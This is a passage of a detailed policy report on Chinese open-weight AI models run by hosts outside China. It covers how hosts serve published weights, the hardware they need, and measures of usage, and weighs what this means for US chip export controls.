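# Chinese open-weight AI models hosted outside China, and what this means for chip export controls

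## The argument from deployment scale and the objection from open weights

Several Chinese companies publish their AI models for anyone to download. The best known are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). Many companies in the United States, Europe and elsewhere run these models on their own chips, often as a paid service. The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Supporters of the restrictions at first argued mostly that they would keep China from building good models. Now that Chinese models are good, many supporters rely on a second argument, that with fewer chips China can deploy less AI, however good its models are. Foreign hosting complicates that argument because a Chinese model in a Virginia data centre can run without using any chips that China owns.

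### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists mainly of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns one stretch of text into the next. During training, an algorithm works through enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. Training a leading model ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, but it produces a file that anyone can copy. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from late 2024, Lennart Heim, then an AI hardware specialist at the think tank RAND, described the file as "a few gigabytes or terabytes in size". Heim was worried about spies, since whoever steals the file gets the trained model without paying for the training. A company that publishes its weights gives everyone that same benefit.

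Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are usually parts of words, and the model produces its reply one token at a time. Companies measure and bill usage in tokens. Inference strains hardware differently from training, as Venkat Somala explains in *Ban the H20*, an early 2025 essay on export policy. A chip can process the user's text all at once, but it must generate the reply in sequence, and for every new token it has to fetch a record of the whole exchange so far from memory, so the processor is idle much of the time. Somala estimates that chips use only about 10% of their processing power while generating text, compared with 30 to 50% in training. A chip with modest processing power and plenty of fast memory can therefore be quite good for inference even if it is poor for training.

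A developer trains a given model once but also pays for inference on every request, and requests have been taking more computation. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as web search, may run for hours. Heim gave the example of a model that used to reply in one second and now takes ten, during which nobody else can use the chips.

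American developers generally keep the weights of their strongest models on private servers, so customers can use the models through an app or a programming interface but cannot download the weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, sometimes under a licence that restricts certain uses. "Open source" is a stronger term because, as the Stanford computer scientist James Landay points out in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, a developer can release the weights without disclosing the data and methods behind them.

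### What the United States restricts

US controls on advanced AI chips began on 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. BIS has rewritten the rules repeatedly since. At the end of 2026, an American company needs a licence to sell China an advanced AI chip. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, on several conditions, including that Chinese buyers get no more than half as many units of a product as US customers do. Officials presume refusal for stronger chips and for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Other controls cover chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, the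 fast memory that AI chips need. Since November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence to supply data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The argument from deployment scale

Heim gave that interview just after DeepSeek had come close to matching an OpenAI model, and disagreed with commentators who had concluded that the controls were a failure. Heim argued that controls limit how many chips a country accumulates over the years, so they need not stop any particular training run. The real test might come later, if many Chinese users adopted these systems and the companies had to find the hardware to serve them. Heim read the US government's new restrictions on high-bandwidth memory as aimed at this later stage, since such memory matters more for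 inference than for training, but did not think the official documents gave that as a reason.

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Every user a company serves, and every AI agent it sets to work, consumes inference compute.
2. US controls limit the number and quality of the chips that Chinese companies can use.
3. Chinese models run on chips that Chinese companies own or rent.
4. So China can run fewer AI workers and serve fewer customers than the United States, even if its models are just as good.

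Proponents seldom state the third premise. It hardly needs stating for a closed model, because only the developer has the weights and decides where the model runs.

The first premise is nearly arithmetic. If *C* is the computing power available, *e* is the number of tokens per second each unit of computing power yields, and *t* is the number of tokens per second an average user or agent needs, then *C* × *e* / *t* users or agents can run at once. Chip controls lower *C*. Reasoning models and agents raise *t*, which is why Jordan Schneider, who conducted the ChinaTalk interview, thought they strengthened the case for controls. Clever engineering raises *e*, which Somala saw as a danger because if China had one-fifteenth of the hardware but 30 times the efficiency, it would run twice as much inference as the United States.

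There is some reason to doubt that calculation. It starts from Somala's figure that DeepSeek's R1 model cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, which matches the ratio of the prices the two companies charged, and prices include profit margins. Efficiency gains also tend to spread between countries. DeepSeek published R1, so an American company could run the same model just as efficiently on more and better chips. Heim made the general point that publication spreads such "compute multipliers" widely. If both sides end up with a similar *e*, the remaining difference is in *C*.

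The second premise is true, but estimates of the American lead vary by year and source. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. The ratio would be about 11 or 12 with smuggling at its earlier rate, and would have been less than 4 if Washington had approved the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's flagship chip. *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), by the consultancy Rhodium Group, instead compares all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can access, including rented capacity. It puts the ratio for 2027 at 6 or 7 under a permissive policy and 12 if Washington enforces its controls strictly. By 2030, the ratio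 under strict enforcement could be 17 or only 5, depending on how many chips China manages to make for itself.

Events in 2026 complicated the premise further. Washington approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Most of the Nvidia H200s among them seem not to have arrived. Beijing held up large-scale imports because it wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology, and a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts about 600,000 of the chips in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing is therefore responsible for part of China's shortage. Meanwhile, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5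 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite the controls.

By July 2026, there were signs that China was short of chips for inference. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model near the frontier, on 17 July and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity to serve them. This illustrates the deployment-scale argument, since a lack of hardware limited how many customers the company could serve. Earlier evidence had pointed the other way. In 2024 the historian Chris Miller, the other guest in the ChinaTalk interview, was struck by reports that renting AI chips cost less in China than in the United States, which is odd if they are scarce.

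### What scale is supposed to buy

Proponents expect a larger stock of chips to bring a country several different things, and they often run them together.

One is national capacity, the amount of AI work that a country's own companies, laboratories and government can do. Heim said that with ten times a competitor's compute, "I essentially have 10x more AI agents", or "employees". Somala argued that if AI systems do AI research, more inference means more of them working in parallel, and "even small initial advantages in inference capacity can compound". IFP also counts more inference among the benefits of a lead in compute, because it lets companies answer more queries and spend longer reasoning on each one.

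Another is revenue. Heim said a company short of chips might support 1 million users instead of 10 million. Fewer users bring in less money and less training data, and with less money the company can buy fewer chips for its next model, which makes the shortage worse. IFP worried that sales of the B30A would "arm Chinese cloud providers with US chips to compete globally with American counterparts".

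The last is influence abroad, which proponents say little about. Somala divides the competition into innovation and diffusion ("deploying and scaling" what AI can do), and wants to limit China's inference capacity partly to slow diffusion. IFP warned in an earlier paper that a pending order of 1.3 million H20s, an Nvidia chip built to comply with the controls and unusually good at inference, would help Chinese firms develop frontier models and "deploy them at scale". Neither explains how deployment turns into influence over other countries. Both seem to assume that a country spreads its AI by running it for foreign users, so a country that can't serve many of them won't win them over.

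### The objection from open weights

When Moonshot closed subscriptions, it was already planning to publish K3's weights within days so that other companies could serve the customers it lacked the compute to serve. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have paid for. Chan thought scarce compute made publishing more attractive to Chinese companies, but he did not think the chip controls fully explained why they do it. Sunny Cheung and Wang (2026) go further in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, calling Beijing's support for open weights a deliberate response to its constraints that offsets China's compute deficit.

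Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Sam Bresnick (2026) make the argument from deployment scale most fully in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, a commentary in *Fortune*. American companies design nearly all the AI chips now in data centres, and three American companies hold more than half of the cloud market. Data centres full of those chips rent capacity to inference providers, companies that run models for others, and these providers offer Chinese models alongside American ones. At least 16 providers based outside China sell access to DeepSeek's latest model. Each new data centre that Washington helps to place in Latin America, the Middle East or Southeast Asia is therefore also a potential outlet for Chinese AI. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick expect China to gain soft power and its developers to gain revenue. The general form of their argument is the decoupling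 claim, which holds that with foreign hosting, the adoption and influence of Chinese models are no longer limited by China's own inference capacity.

The paper calls the November rule on renting chips abroad "long-overdue", so it is not arguing against chip controls. It also says that China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, "let alone meet overseas demand". It criticizes Washington's hope of dominating both chips and models, because success with chips can undercut success with models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long made a different objection, that controls push China to build its own chips sooner and give up the leverage that comes from selling it American ones. His objection disputes the second premise, and it would apply equally if every Chinese model were closed.

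The decoupling claim challenges the third premise. Once the weights are public, a host in Texas can serve a user in São Paulo, and the *C* in the formula is then the hardware that hosts around the world choose to devote to the model, which limits on sales to China do not reduce. To the extent that foreign hosts serve the model, the conclusion about serving foreign customers no longer follows from a shortage of chips in China. US controls can still affect hosts elsewhere, since the November rule, as Morrison Foerster explain, also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

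Even if the claim is correct, the other premises and much of the conclusion still hold. Inference still takes chips, and the chips the Texan host uses to serve the customer in São Paulo add nothing to the number of agents available to a hospital in Chengdu or to the researchers training DeepSeek's next model. This matters more if Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of Congress, is right that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching artificial general intelligence than about using AI as a general-purpose technology. That aim requires a great deal of inference at home. The rise of Chinese models also need not make hardware look less important. With American and Chinese models nearing parity, CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* treats compute as "the deciding factor" and urges Washington to press its advantage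 in chip factories, power and grid capacity.

The dispute depends on facts that neither side's premises supply. If most foreign users of Chinese models still reach them through the developers' own services, on chips that China owns or rents, the third premise holds in practice and the objection is mostly theoretical. If they use foreign hosts, it matters who keeps the revenue, since Heim's cycle of revenue and reinvestment depends on income that reaches the developer. It also matters whether Beijing gains any influence over the users of a model that an American company runs and may have modified, and how much of national capacity consists of work that no foreign host will do for China. China can rely on foreign-owned chips only as long as their owners, and the owners' governments, allow it.

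## How a published model becomes a service outside China

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, a week after it stopped taking new subscribers. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that customers could buy K3 that same day from seven providers through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Most of the seven charged Moonshot's own prices, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

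A small self-funded company called umans.ai also started serving K3 that day, without an agreement with Moonshot or advance notice. It is a third-party host, a company that runs someone else's model on chips it owns or rents and sells access to the model. *Kimi K3 from day zero* (2026), its engineers' account of that week, covers most of what a host has to do.

### From download to paid service

The host first downloads the weights. Moonshot published K3's weights on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models, as 96 files totalling about 1.56 terabytes. Downloading them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 20 minutes.

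The weights are only numbers, so the host also needs software to do the model's calculations. Two free programs, vLLM and SGLang, do this for a wide range of published models. They load the weights onto the chips, group incoming requests into batches and keep a record of each conversation in memory. K3 needed some new engineering because most of its layers keep a fixed-size summary of the conversation, while older designs keep a record that grows with the text. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that the developers had to redesign how vLLM reuses work when several requests begin with the same text. They previewed the changes a week before the release. On release day, anyone with eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips could start K3 with one command.

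Outsiders also made K3 cheaper to run. Moonshot released a fast program for one of the model's core calculations, and Shikhar Mishra, an independent programmer, improved it for Nvidia's H100 chip. The vLLM team tested the improved version on newer chips within a day and adopted it. Moonshot can use the improved code too.

K3 is far too big for one chip, so the software splits it across several. One method cuts each layer's matrices into slices, and every chip works on every token. Another uses K3's mixture-of-experts design, in which many of the weights sit in 896 blocks called experts and each token uses only 16 of them, so different chips can hold different experts. According to the vLLM team, slicing gives each user faster replies, while spreading the experts widely serves more users at once but can slow each reply because the chips have to exchange so much data. Hosts can also use one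 group of chips to read prompts and another to write replies, since the two jobs strain hardware differently. The umans.ai engineers got their best results that way, using two servers with eight B300s each to produce a total of 1,163 tokens per second across 64 simultaneous requests.

A host can also compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits than the 16 that many models use. Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its weights at 4 bits, so the download is already compressed and there is no larger original to convert, as Runpod's *deploying kimi k3 in 4 bit on a single 8xb300 pod* points out.

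Choices like these can change how well a model performs. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, cite a test in which Zhipu's GLM-4.6 scored anywhere from roughly 0% to 85% on the same science questions, depending on which company served it. They attribute this to differences in the hosts' hardware and software, which hosts seldom disclose. K3's scores vary much less between hosts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis compared each host with a reference version in *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, and the scores ranged from 95% to 101% of the reference. Databricks scored lowest, and it also accepts only about a fifth as much text at a time as the others.

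Finally, the host gives customers access to the model through a programming interface and bills them by the token. The interface usually copies the format of OpenAI's, so customers whose software already works with OpenAI's models may have to change little more than an address and a model name. Engineers at umans.ai spent the days after the download comparing hardware and checking that K3 could use software tools reliably. They opened the service to all customers on 1 August.

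### What returns to the developer and what stays behind

This process sends nothing back to Moonshot. Customers' requests go to the host's servers, and the host decides what to keep. For example, when Amazon added Alibaba's Qwen3 and a new DeepSeek model to its cloud, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon does not share customers' inputs and outputs with the models' developers. The developer therefore does not get the training data that, in Heim's argument, comes with more users. However, the standard command for starting K3 lets Python code from Moonshot's download run on the host's machine, so a careful host will read that code first.

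Moonshot does not automatically get paid when another company hosts its model. The umans.ai engineers write that no revenue flows between their company and Moonshot. They contrast this with partner programmes, in which chosen hosts such as Fireworks and Baseten prepare for a release in advance and share revenue with the developer. K3's licence requires larger hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

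The developer also can't switch off a published model. DeepSeek replaced its V4.1 Flash model with a newer version in October 2026, but 14 companies, not including DeepSeek, were still selling the old one at the start of December, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets its own retirement dates, and in its documentation page *Kimi K2.5* it commits to keeping that older Moonshot model until at least 27 January 2027. Because a developer can't recall the weights, it has to deal with a model's dangerous abilities before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of K3's successor.

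Moonshot published K3's weights but not the size of the training data or the methods used to collect and label it, according to NVIDIA (2026), which offers K3 as a trial service. A host can therefore run K3 or train it further, but can't repeat the original training or work out from the weights how Moonshot will build the next model.

A host outside China has to wait for new versions. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October 2026 and had released the weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). For about two weeks only Moonshot could offer the new model, and it could have chosen not to release the weights at all. The weights also don't include the developer's apps. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists products including a chat app, a browser extension and tools for making slides and spreadsheets. A host's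 customers get only the model and have to find or write such tools themselves.

### Who runs the models

Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick based their count of at least 16 hosts headquartered outside China on listings for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, the version DeepSeek released in October. The 14 companies still selling its predecessor in December are a slightly different group and include at least one Chinese company, SiliconFlow. For Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis listed 11 services in late November, ten of them run by companies other than Moonshot. All these figures are minimums because they cover only hosts that Artificial Analysis tracks, which leaves out some, such as umans.ai.

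The largest hosts are general cloud companies. Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting ready-to-use models, offered DeepSeek-V3.1 from Ohio and Jakarta by October 2025 (AWS, *DeepSeek, OpenAI, and Qwen models available in Amazon Bedrock in additional Regions*, 2025). Four months later, Amazon added six more open-weight models in one day, all of them Chinese (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). By August 2026, customers could use DeepSeek V3.2 from 11 Bedrock regions, including São Paulo, Mumbai and London. Existing Amazon customers can try any of these models without finding a new supplier. Programmers can also pick DeepSeek, MiniMax or Qwen from a menu in Amazon's coding tool Kiro, and Amazon runs all three in Northern Virginia (Kiro, *DeepSeek, MiniMax, and Qwen now available as open weight model options*).

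Large clouds can be slow to add new models. *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026), a reference guide on an AWS employee's site, shows that in mid-August the models on Amazon's Bedrock service from the leading Chinese developers were still roughly a generation behind. Bedrock did not have K3 then, but did by late November. A customer that didn't want to wait could rent Amazon's machines and load the newest weights itself.

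Specialised hosts are usually quicker. Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten are American companies whose main business is running models, many of them open-weight, for other firms. Some hosts own few chips or none. The umans.ai engineers ran K3 on machines rented from Amazon. If a customer reached them through a router, the router company, umans.ai and Amazon would all handle the request to a model made by a fourth company.

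Because these companies sell the same model, they compete on price and speed. The most expensive host of the old DeepSeek V4.1 Flash charged about five times as much as the cheapest, but it was also the quickest to start answering. Foreign hosts can also be faster and more reliable than the developer. In the late November figures for K3, Moonshot's own service took 48 seconds to start answering, the longest of the 11 services, and failed on 8.8% of requests. Fireworks, Baseten, Databricks and Bedrock took 18 to 20 seconds and had no failures. A chip shortage would explain Moonshot's results, but the company had launched K3.1 Pro by then and may have moved its chips to the newer model.

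European hosts also sell Chinese models. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, is one of the ten outside companies on the K3 list. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash compared to other AI models*, a page from the Swedish router Opper, lets buyers check whether the model is available on servers in the European Union and whether the host stores their data. Routers like Opper and OpenRouter can also send a request elsewhere when one host is full or drops the model, which makes any single host less important.

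Other organisations self-host, which means they run a downloaded model for their own purposes on hardware they own or rent. Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, has published *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide to running Moonshot's earlier model on Nvidia's eight-chip H200 server. Dell lists one of its B300 servers as compatible with K3 in its copy of *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of the model. Self-hosting appeals to organisations because their prompts and documents never leave the organisation. For the same reason, outsiders can't count this use, and Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond DeepSeek* that no central source has complete information on where open models run.

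The smallest models run on personal computers. Ríos and colleagues describe how programmers use free tools such as llama.cpp and Ollama to run models on their own machines, and note that recent Apple laptops are convenient for this.

### Memory and who can run what

Whether someone can run a model depends first on having enough memory to hold its weights. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits stored for each, divided by eight. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits each. The actual file is 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter on average, because Moonshot left some parts of the model at 16 bits and the compressed weights need extra numbers to scale them.

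K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters, called the active parameters, for any given token. This greatly reduces the computation but does little to reduce the memory needed, because the next token may need different experts and the chips have to keep all of them loaded.

AI servers commonly hold eight chips. Eight of Nvidia's H200s have 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB together, which is too little for K3. Eight B200s have 1,536 GB, which is still about 25 GB short. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB, which leaves roughly 740 GB for the conversations in progress and other working data. The vLLM team writes that K3 can "barely fit" even on the B300s.

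Owners of older chips have to join several servers together to run Kimi K3. The H200 configuration in vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) uses 16 chips, while NVIDIA's deployment guide, *kimi k3*, specifies 32. The British cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, although H100s are not on vLLM's list of suitable hardware.

Other Chinese models need anything from a laptop to most of a rack:

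| Model | Parameters | Size of weights | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | about 4 billion | 9.3 GB | laptop with 16 GB |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 9 billion | 19.3 GB | laptop with 32 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 304 billion | 167 GB | two H200s (282 GB) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | eight B300s (2,304 GB) |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 4,892 GB | 24 B300s (6,912 GB) |

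Qwen3.8 has fewer parameters than K3 but takes up three times the space because Alibaba published it at 16 bits per parameter. Alibaba also offers an 8-bit version, which should take up about 2,450 GB, still slightly too much for eight B300s. Compressed to 4 bits, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B would take up about 5 GB and fit on most recent laptops.

Fitting a model's weights in memory is not enough to run a usable service. The umans.ai engineers' first working setup, on 16 B200s, could safely handle only two AI agents at a time. With four or eight, memory filled up and the work stalled. A single B300 server did much better, producing 552 tokens per second across 16 requests. But the engineers concluded that a commercial service should start with 32 B300s, and that a host needs more groups of 32 to stay online when one group fails.

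Few organisations could keep that much hardware busy. If a typical request has 8,192 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, as in the umans.ai tests, it costs about 4 cents at Moonshot's prices. Renting Hyperstack's 32 chips for an hour costs $64, which would buy around 1,600 such requests. A company would have to send a request about every two seconds, day and night, before renting the chips became cheaper than buying tokens, assuming the chips could handle that many requests. The comparison is rough, since newer chips do more work per dollar and hosts may charge less for text they have processed before. Still, a host can combine requests from hundreds of customers in different time zones, unlike a single law firm or hospital. Some organisations will pay extra to keep their data on site.

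Anyone with a decent laptop can run a small Qwen model without permission, though it will be much weaker than K3. A medium-sized company can run DeepSeek V4 Flash on part of one server, and that may be enough for many purposes. Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, thought it might be the best value of any model available at the time. Anyone may also download K3, but most people outside China who want to use it have to buy access from Moonshot or from a company that can keep dozens of advanced chips in use.

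### Three ways of running Chinese models abroad

A company in Jakarta might use a Chinese model running on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. This could happen under three arrangements, which are easy to confuse because the model, the chips and even the town might be the same in all of them.

In one arrangement, a foreign company, such as an American cloud company or a specialised host, downloads the weights, runs them on chips it controls, and bills a customer in Jakarta, for example. The Chinese developer used chips to train the model but doesn't have to supply any to answer the customer's requests. The service would therefore continue even if every Chinese developer lost its computing power, at least until customers wanted a newer model.

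In another arrangement, a Chinese company rents the chips. Moonshot, for example, pays the data centre's owner to use the server and runs its own service there over the internet. The chips belong to a foreign owner and have never entered China, but Moonshot decides what they do. It receives customers' prompts and payments, and if the contract allows, it can use the same chips at night to train its next model. This is remote access, which the US rule of November 2026 targets. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick distinguish it from foreign hosting for this reason. They expect the rule to help American laboratories pull further ahead, but not to stop data centres that use American chips from serving Chinese models.

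Third, a Chinese cloud company such as Alibaba may run the data centre itself, and so control the chips even though they are outside China. It can then serve Chinese models to local customers, rent the chips to other Chinese developers or use them for its own research.

All three arrangements let Chinese AI models run on chips outside China. Only service by a foreign company requires no computing power under Chinese control, so the decoupling claim depends on that arrangement alone. Any count of the computing power Chinese companies can use should include the chips they rent and the data centres they own abroad, along with the hardware in China. Controls that reach those chips and data centres still limit how much AI Chinese companies can deploy.

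It can be hard for outsiders to tell which arrangement a service uses. A third-party host may itself be Chinese, like SiliconFlow, and a developer's own service may run partly on chips rented abroad. Hosts seldom disclose their hardware, so worldwide sales of tokens from Kimi or DeepSeek models do not show who controlled the chips that produced them.

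## How much Chinese models are used, and on whose chips

Nobody can count every use of a model that anyone can download, so researchers rely on partial measures such as downloads, traffic through routers and mentions in scientific papers. Congress has also questioned a few companies. By most of these measures, Chinese models are well ahead of other open-weight models, and on the router OpenRouter they are also ahead of closed American models. Finding out who ran the models is much harder. The best figures on that cover only a small part of the market, and the traffic they describe would occupy between 5,000 and 30,000 H100 chips.

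### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, downloads of these models had reached 2.04 billion. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of them, American models for 723 million and European models for 163 million. American models had been ahead until the summer of 2025.

Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are models made by training a published model further. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69% of February's new derivatives and 942 million of the downloads.

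A download in these figures is any request for a model's files. An automated software test that fetches the same small model every hour adds 24 downloads a day, but Amazon could copy a DeepSeek model to data centres on four continents after a single download. Downloads are therefore a poor guide to large-scale hosting, the kind of use that matters most for chip controls.

The downloads are also mostly of small models, with about three quarters going to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models were downloaded 32.9 million times, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Many of these small models run on a laptop, so controls on data-centre chips could hardly have slowed their spread. But the small models also can't do much of the work that supporters of the controls envision for millions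 of AI agents.

Among large models, the Chinese lead is less clear. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with what is typical for its size and age. Two American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the typical number, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 had well under the typical number. Downloads may understate DeepSeek's use, since most people who use a model that large buy access from a host rather than download it.

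Two committees of the US House of Representatives put Chinese models at 41% of downloads over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Lambert and Brand's totals work out to 56%, but they cover a different period and leave out image generators and other models that don't produce text, which the committees may have counted.

### Router traffic

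Routers count tokens, so their figures are closer to actual use. OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz studied 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic and found that Chinese open-weight models had 1.2% of it in late 2024 and nearly 30% at times in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Lambert and Brand also used OpenRouter's data, but they only had figures for the ten most-used open models each month. The Chinese share of those models' traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. This is compatible with the lower figure, which is a share of all traffic, including closed models such as GPT and Claude.

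The Chinese share of all traffic has grown a great deal since then. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. The remaining 80 trillion went to models further down the list, so the Chinese share of all traffic was between 53% and 91%. A year earlier, OpenRouter handled 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one Chinese model, MiniMax M2, was in the top nine.

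DeepSeek accounts for most of this. Its share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from just under 10% at the start of 2026 to 5% early in the year, before its V4 models came out in April, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share*. By late November, two versions of one model, V4.1 Flash, had 38%. The newer version, 1017, from October, processed 65 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. The following week it processed 100 trillion, and the ranked Chinese models together processed 166 trillion, up 49% from the week before, according to 金融界's *OpenRouter最新数据测算* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial news site.

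Growth that fast probably comes much more from a few programs that use enormous numbers of tokens than from new customers. The five apps that sent the most traffic to the older V4.1 Flash in November were all agents or tools for running them, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026). Hermes Agent, a free program that runs continuously on a user's behalf, came first with 10.3 trillion tokens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, came second, so some programmers evidently run it with DeepSeek's model instead of Claude.

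Agents inflate token counts because they usually resend the whole conversation at every step. If an agent reads 50,000 tokens of code and then takes 100 steps to fix a bug, the host receives at least 5 million tokens of input, nearly all of it repeated. Hosts cache the results of earlier calculations and charge very little for repeated text. In early December, about 90% of the input to V4.1 Flash was repeated text, averaged across the hosts in OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. If the weekly rankings count repeated text like any other, as they seem to, a large part of those 210 trillion tokens required hardly any new computation.

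OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They want to switch easily between models, often to save money, so cheap Chinese models suit them well. Yicai Global warns that OpenRouter's rankings leave out developers' own services, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps. These omissions probably make the Chinese models' share look larger than it is, since most customers of the big American companies buy from them directly. But the rankings also exclude every Qwen or DeepSeek request on Amazon Bedrock.

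Vercel, a company that hosts websites, runs another router. Its *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* reports that DeepSeek had 17% of the router's tokens in May 2026 but a low share of customers' spending. The same gap appears on OpenRouter, where Anthropic had only about 12% of the tokens but took in roughly half the money, as Fortune (2026) reported in August.

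By November some Chinese models were earning more. Coding accounted for 16.2% of all spending on OpenRouter, and Kimi K3.1 Pro received 10.1% of that, second to Claude Opus 5.5 with 22%. These figures come from 刘 (2026), *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, a longer Chinese version of the Yicai story. DeepSeek's 1017 version, which processed by far the most tokens on the platform, received 5.2% of spending on coding.

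### Scientific papers

Download and router figures combine users in China with users elsewhere. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) partly separates the two groups by using the author institutions listed on scientific papers.

Dunivin searched 21 million papers for the names of language models, then used software to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Papers that used a single family of models are the best evidence of what researchers choose, because papers that compare many models include Qwen almost as a matter of course. In the first half of 2026, 22.0% of the single-family papers used Qwen. OpenAI's GPT models still led with 44.2%, down from 80.9% in 2023.

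Much of Qwen's rise comes from researchers in China. Among 2026 papers with a Chinese institution, 37.1% used a Chinese open-weight model, after statistical adjustment. Among papers with no visible link to China, 9.2% used one, and 18.5% used an open-weight model from outside China.

Papers come out months after the work, and each counts once, whether the work took ten prompts or ten million. Scientists may also choose differently from companies. Still, this measure separates foreign users from Chinese ones, and the foreign rate is only a quarter of the Chinese rate. Chinese models have some serious users abroad, including Dunivin, who works in Stuttgart and used DeepSeek V4 Flash to label the examples that trained the study's software.

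### What companies told Congress

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies that use Chinese models. The committees had obtained documents and briefings from three of the companies. Both chairmen are Republicans who want companies to use these models less, so they had some reason to make the use look widespread. But the figures come from the companies, which had strong reason to understate it.

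Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. According to Bot Mutiny, the models run on servers in the United States that belong to Airbnb's service providers. Airbnb has no agreement with Alibaba or any other Chinese developer and has paid none of them.

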